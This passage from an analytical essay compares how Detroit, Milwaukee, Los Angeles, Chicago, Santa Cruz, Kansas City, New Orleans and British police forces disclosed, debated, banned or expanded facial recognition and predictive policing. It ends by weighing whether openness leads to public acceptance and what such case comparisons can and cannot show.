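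Posting the report a few days late cuts into the 14 days that are the only time residents have to read it, find someone who understands it and arrange to speak. The court found a breach three years later, when it was too late to restore that time and the contract had less than nine months to run. Unless the lower court finds a remedy, a department that publishes late risks little more than a lawsuit.

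The ordinance seems to have made disclosure more routine. The City of Detroit's *City CIOGS Spec Reports and Documents* includes the transport department's July 2025 report on cameras for city buses, submitted for the council to review and approve. Sponsors could have avoided such questions more easily in 2017.

Sheffield, who once voted against the software, became mayor in January 2026. Face searches continue on a small scale under the agreement with the state police. Her police department also plans to seek bids to replace ShotSpotter, according to The Detroit News' *Detroit police will request bids to replace ShotSpotter tech*. Denzel McCampbell, a council member who is "very skeptical" of surveillance technology, would rather put more money into community violence intervention. A new contract will have to go through the ordinance again, and residents will soon see whether the city publishes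 on time this time.

Cameras made by Flock Safety, which record passing cars' number plates, have raised the same questions. CBS News' *Questions remain over the future of Flock camera use in Detroit* (2026) reported that the cameras' future in the city was still undecided in October 2026, and that the company was promising that a tool to help audit their use would be compulsory by the end of the year.

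### Milwaukee: a ban without a law

Milwaukee's police never bought facial recognition software, but for two to three years they sent pictures to other agencies that had it. They told the city's Fire and Police Commission about this only in April 2025, when they proposed getting their own software. Under the proposal, the company Biometrica would give them two free licences in exchange for 2.5 million booking photographs. One licence would go to a regional intelligence centre that the police run with the federal Department of Homeland Security, according to WPR's *Milwaukee police might trade 2.5M mugshots for facial recognition technology*.

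In May, a majority of the city council wrote to the police chief, Jeffrey Norman, to oppose facial recognition, and in July the city's Equal Rights Commission voted unanimously against it. In November, the ACLU of Wisconsin learned that the police had borrowed searches in 18 investigations (Morales and Gutierrez, 2026, *How public concern stopped facial recognition technology in Milwaukee*). Norman had made no decision, and most people assumed that the searches had stopped while his staff wrote a policy.

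On 5 February 2026, more than 60 residents attended a commission meeting that lasted about five hours. Every member of the public who spoke opposed the technology, according to TMJ4's *MKE police chief outlines facial recognition limits as residents voice concerns* (2026). Some talked about false matches. Paul Smith, a member of the Oneida Nation, said his father could unlock his phone because their faces were so alike. Many others were more worried about the federal government, which was then arresting thousands of people in an immigration crackdown in neighbouring Minnesota. A promise from Milwaukee's police to search only for violent criminals could not resolve this fear, because the speakers doubted that the city could keep federal agents away from its data.

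Commissioner Krissie Fung asked whether Milwaukee police were still using borrowed facial recognition searches, and Inspector Paul Lough said they were, as needed. The department still had no written procedure for them. WUWM's *Milwaukee commission finds out MPD is using facial recognition tech* (2026) reported that Heather Hough, the chief's head of staff, had earlier asked the commission to acknowledge that the police had disclosed the practice themselves. Her request was fair, since nobody had forced them to disclose it in April 2025. But Commissioner Bree Spencer, who had not realised that the searches continued, told the police, "My trust is diminished".

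The next day Norman banned all use of facial recognition. The department said it still thought the technology was useful but that "public trust is far more valuable". It also mentioned "national circumstances", presumably the immigration arrests.

Public anger was probably not the only reason for the halt. Jannene (2026), in *Facing Pushback, MPD Halts Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, explains that Act 12, a 2023 state law, transferred the power to write police policy from the commission to the chief. The commission can still issue directives to the chief, and three of its members had talked openly at the meeting about doing so. The council can change a police policy by a two-thirds vote, but only if a written policy exists.

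Rejecting a policy takes two-thirds of the council, or 10 of its 15 members. The letter of May 2025 had 10 signatures by Jannene's count and 11 by Morales and Gutierrez's, so the signatories could have rejected any policy Norman produced if they had voted as they wrote. Norman said he was "slow walking" the policy so that he could hear more views. That may well have been his motive, but the delay also left the council unable to do anything about the searches, because it had no policy to reject. Scott Spiker, who chairs the council's public safety committee, had lost patience and told the police it was "time to get off the pot".

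The police union said it was "deeply concerned and disappointed" by the ban, according to the Wisconsin Examiner's *Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it* (2026). The union argued that the searches give detectives leads in violent cases and do not replace ordinary police work. Its president, Alex Ayala, spoke of victims "waiting for justice" in FOX6's *Milwaukee Police Department facial recognition technology banned*. None of the reports of the hearing mentions a crime victim who spoke in favour of the technology. Few victims may support it, or a long evening meeting full of opponents may have discouraged those who do from speaking.

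The county sheriff had also signed a letter of intent with Biometrica and then dropped the idea. Mike Carriere, a volunteer on the sheriff's advisory board, told Morales and Gutierrez that he wasn't sure whether the protests were the reason. The board's next meeting had been cancelled, so he hadn't been able to ask.

Norman's ban is an order from the chief, who can withdraw it. *Critics still wary of facial recognition technology use by law enforcement* (Blake, 2026) reports that the police said they might return to the subject once they have a policy. Campaigners therefore want permanent rules. When the police tightened their use of Flock's cameras in August 2026, the ACLU of Wisconsin (2026) welcomed the change but said the police should not be "responsible for policing themselves".

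### The old cases

A ban on new searches doesn't affect people whom police have already charged. In September 2026 Milwaukee County was still prosecuting cases in which police had used facial recognition, the Milwaukee Neighborhood News Service reported. The district attorney, Kent Lovern, said his office tells the defence whatever it knows about a search. His deputy, Matthew Torbenson, described a 2021 home invasion and sexual assault case in which a search had suggested about five suspects. Detectives settled on one of them after other evidence, including an identification by his former wife, pointed to him. Prosecutors gave the defence all the names.

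The prosecutors chose to describe this case, so it may not be typical, but it shows how a search ought to work. An identification by someone who knew the man well is much better evidence than a stranger's choice from a line-up, and a defence lawyer who has all five names can ask about the other four.

Prosecutors can disclose only what the police tell them. The ACLU of Wisconsin checked the police reports in 16 cases that the department had presented as examples of facial recognition. Its advocacy director, Amanda Merkwae, told the commission in February that "a handful" did not mention the technology, and in September she said "many". Because the department chose these examples itself, its less prominent cases are unlikely to be better documented. The police have records of their searches only from 2024 onwards. Public defenders now train their lawyers to look for vague phrases such as "investigative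 lead" that may conceal a search.

New Jersey went further in June 2026, when its Supreme Court ruled that the state must disclose any use of facial recognition to the defendant (Lesley, 2026, *In New Jersey, Fair Trials Demand Facial Recognition Disclosure*). Such a rule protects people even where the police keep using the technology. It could also help researchers count wrongful arrests.

### How three prediction programmes ended

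Los Angeles, Chicago and Santa Cruz all gave up predictive policing between 2017 and 2020, but their officials gave different reasons.

In Los Angeles, Chief Michel Moore ended Operation LASER in April 2019, a month after the inspector general criticised its list of "chronic offenders". He kept PredPol until April 2020, when he dropped it and said the pandemic had left the department short of money. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, which had campaigned against both programmes for years, saw the decision as a victory for residents. It later argued that the department had continued much the same approach under a new name, "data-informed community-focused policing".

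Both explanations for the end of PredPol could be true. A chief who has to cut something will probably start with a programme that brings protesters to every meeting and whose benefits the inspector general could not establish. But an official who ends a programme for lack of money hasn't conceded that the critics were right, and he can restart it when the money returns.

Chicago's police ended their heat list in November 2019 without much public explanation, about when its federal grant ran out. The inspector general published criticisms of the list two months later. Nobody held a vote, so officials had no occasion to defend the list, and residents like Robert McDaniel had no occasion to tell a public body how the list had affected them.

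Police in Santa Cruz, a small city in California, were among the first to try the predictive policing software PredPol, in 2011, and the trial received plenty of publicity. A new police chief, Andy Mills, stopped using the software in 2017, and in June 2020 the city council passed a law banning predictive policing and facial recognition. Mills supported the ban and said that predictive policing had tended to put officers in conflict with communities. The council may lift the ban on a technology only if it finds that peer-reviewed research supports the technology and that it will protect civil rights and not perpetuate bias.

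The ban took away nothing that Santa Cruz's police were still using, which must have made it easier to pass. But the ban is harder to reverse than the decisions in the two larger cities, because a future chief would have to persuade the council in public, with evidence.

### Kansas City's buses

Some public bodies are expanding their use of facial recognition. The Kansas City Area Transportation Authority signed a three-year contract with SafeSpace Global on 24 July 2025. Cameras on its buses were to scan passengers' faces and compare them with lists of banned riders, missing people and some people wanted by the police. About two weeks later, KCUR's *Some Kansas City buses will get AI-powered cameras with 'facial recognition' tech* (2025) reported the cameras to the public as part of a set of safety improvements.

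Residents therefore heard about the plan after the authority had signed the contract, but long before any camera could scan them, which is better than what happened in Detroit. They did not see the terms. The Kansas City Defender, which opposes the scheme, later obtained the contract and reported in *The KCATA Surveillance Files* that it renews automatically, includes a confidentiality clause and has no data protection policy.

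The authority had promoted the cameras ahead of the 2026 football World Cup, but the tournament began without them. The Associated Press (2026) reported that Missouri refused to contribute money because of the facial recognition, and that the authority turned to local and federal funds. Tyler Means, its chief mobility officer, wasn't worried about the objections. He said that the buses had always had cameras and that people would realise in time that "it didn't really feel any different".

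A camera that checks every passenger against a list does more than one that only records the bus, though Means may be right about how passengers will feel. Jay Stanley of the ACLU told the Associated Press that until recently American authorities had rarely used live face recognition in public spaces. Detroit's experience is also a warning for Means, since residents there grew used to the green lights but many still objected when they learned about the face searches.

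In June 2026 the authority still hoped to start the pilot in the autumn, according to KCUR's *Kansas City bus agency wants to use AI facial recognition* (2026), and one of its own commissioners had joined national campaign groups in raising privacy concerns. Mass Transit's *KCATA knows it has a trust issue*, a column opposing the pilot, says it would cover about nine buses. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition plan for Kansas City buses stalls as privacy debate widens* described the plan as delayed but not abandoned. The Defender reports that officials have said the programme ended before it began. If so, opponents still have reason to keep watching, because the contract renews unless somebody ends it.

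### New Orleans: alerts from a private network

New Orleans police got around the city's rules on facial recognition with the help of a private organisation. In 2022 the city council relaxed an earlier ban and let the police request face searches for suspects in violent crimes. *The Washington Post* reported in May 2025 that officers had also been receiving live alerts since early 2023 from Project NOLA, a non-profit run by a former police officer. Its cameras scanned passers-by for faces on a watchlist and sent any matches to officers' phones. The council's rules did not provide for this, and the public did not know about it.

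The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, had paused the alerts in April, shortly before the article appeared, while she checked whether they were lawful. In May, ten men escaped from the city's jail. Project NOLA's cameras spotted some of them in the French Quarter, which gave supporters an example of what the network could do. Council members then discussed an ordinance that would allow live recognition. The discovery that police had gone beyond the old rules led to a proposal to relax them, while a similar discovery in Milwaukee led to a ban.

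Oversight in the two cities has the same weakness. A council usually controls a technology by voting on the contract, but there is no contract when the police borrow searches from a neighbour or accept free alerts from a charity. Detroit's ordinance is better designed because it covers the use of surveillance technology as well as its purchase, though residents still have to find out that the police are using it.

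### Britain expands while it consults

The largest expansion is in Britain. The Home Office consulted on a new legal framework from December 2025 to February 2026. It asked, among other things, how serious an offence should be before the police may use facial recognition, who should authorise its use, and whether a single regulator should oversee it. Two weeks before the consultation closed, the government announced 40 more vans for live facial recognition, which would bring the total to 50.

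People who answered the consultation could influence only the rules for an expansion that the government had already decided on. Ministers could defend this order, since the police already used the technology under existing law, polls showed wide support for finding serious criminals with it, and a few more months without vans might have left more offenders at large. Craig regretted the same order in Detroit, where the money came before the policy. The King's College London survey found that many British people want the opposite order.

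Individual police forces also make their own decisions. Essex paused its cameras after a study of bias, and Scotland has held back. In July 2026, Nottinghamshire's police announced that they would use live facial recognition to identify criminals and protect vulnerable people, and described it as "just another tool to fight crime". The following month, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and seven British groups, including Liberty and Big Brother Watch, asked the force to stop at once. Their first objection was that a system that scans everyone who walks past "treats everyone as a suspect by default" (Collings, 2026, *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police*).

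The force says an officer with a camera does the same job as one standing in the street with a sheet of photographs, only faster. That is right about the purpose, but campaigners say the scan is closer to taking a fingerprint from everyone who passes, and they are right about the number of people affected. London's low rate of false alerts would not settle the disagreement, because the campaigners would object to the scan even if the software never made a mistake.

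### Does openness bring acceptance?

Early notice, a binding vote and an independent review might make people more willing to accept a police technology. The American cases give some idea of whether they do.

| Case | When the public learned of it | Who made the decision | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detroit, face searches | Widely known in 2019, two years after the purchase | Council (money), police board (rules) | Allowed, with tighter limits |
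| Milwaukee, face searches | 2025, after two to three years of use | Police chief | Banned for now |
| Santa Cruz, crime prediction | 2011, at the start | Council | Banned by law in 2020 |
| Kansas City, bus cameras | 2025, after the contract but before any use | Transport authority | Stalled |
| New Orleans, live alerts | 2025, after two years of use | Police superintendent | Paused in 2025 |

Late disclosure did damage. Spencer said it had lowered her trust, and Craig thought he should have gone to the board first. But early disclosure might not have won people over. Santa Cruz advertised its software from the first day and still banned it. Many speakers in Milwaukee objected to the technology itself, and Spencer said that public opposition on that scale would have decided the matter for her even if the software were "the best thing ever".

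The record on binding votes is also mixed. Detroit's board and council both voted, and the losing side then challenged the decisions through the charter, the ordinance and the courts. Perhaps that counts as a kind of acceptance, since the campaigners kept using the city's institutions, but they did not accept the face searches.

Independent reviews came before some of the decisions to end or pause programmes, notably in Los Angeles and Essex. In Milwaukee, the Policing Project at New York University told the commission that the benefits were unproven and the risks real. It recommended that any city that wants the technology start with a pilot planned with the community. One commissioner, Jeff Spence, replied that Milwaukee seemed to have started "on the wrong foot", without any outreach. A favourable review may make people more confident in a tool, but none of these five cities got one, so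 they provide no evidence either way.

A more basic problem with learning from these cities is that they are well known because people there fought over the technology. A city where everyone quietly accepted it would not be on the list. Suppose that 200 cities start using face searches and 100 of them tell residents first. Disputes break out in 10 of those 100 cities and in 30 of the others, so they are two-thirds less common where residents were told. Someone who reads only about the 40 disputes will see that 10 happened in cities that told residents first, and may conclude that telling them makes no difference.

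Public anger can also lead councils to hold votes and commission reviews, so a comparison could make the votes and reviews look like the cause of opposition. The cities differ in other ways too. Milwaukee's hearing took place during the immigration arrests in Minnesota, Detroit's contract vote came after George Floyd's murder, and New Orleans had a jailbreak. Even without accounting for such events, the table has too few cities to cover the eight possible combinations of three yes-or-no factors.

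Researchers need a better measure of acceptance than the outcome of a vote. Detroit kept a technology that a large share of its residents disliked, and Milwaukee residents who did not speak up may have wanted the one their city banned. Researchers could survey residents of many cities before and after a disclosure law takes effect and compare the change with cities without one, much as Circo and colleagues compared Green Light sites with other properties. They would also need to ask people on the losing side of each decision whether they thought it was fair. Detroit's panel survey began five years before the ordinance passed, but it did not include direct questions about the cameras until a year after.
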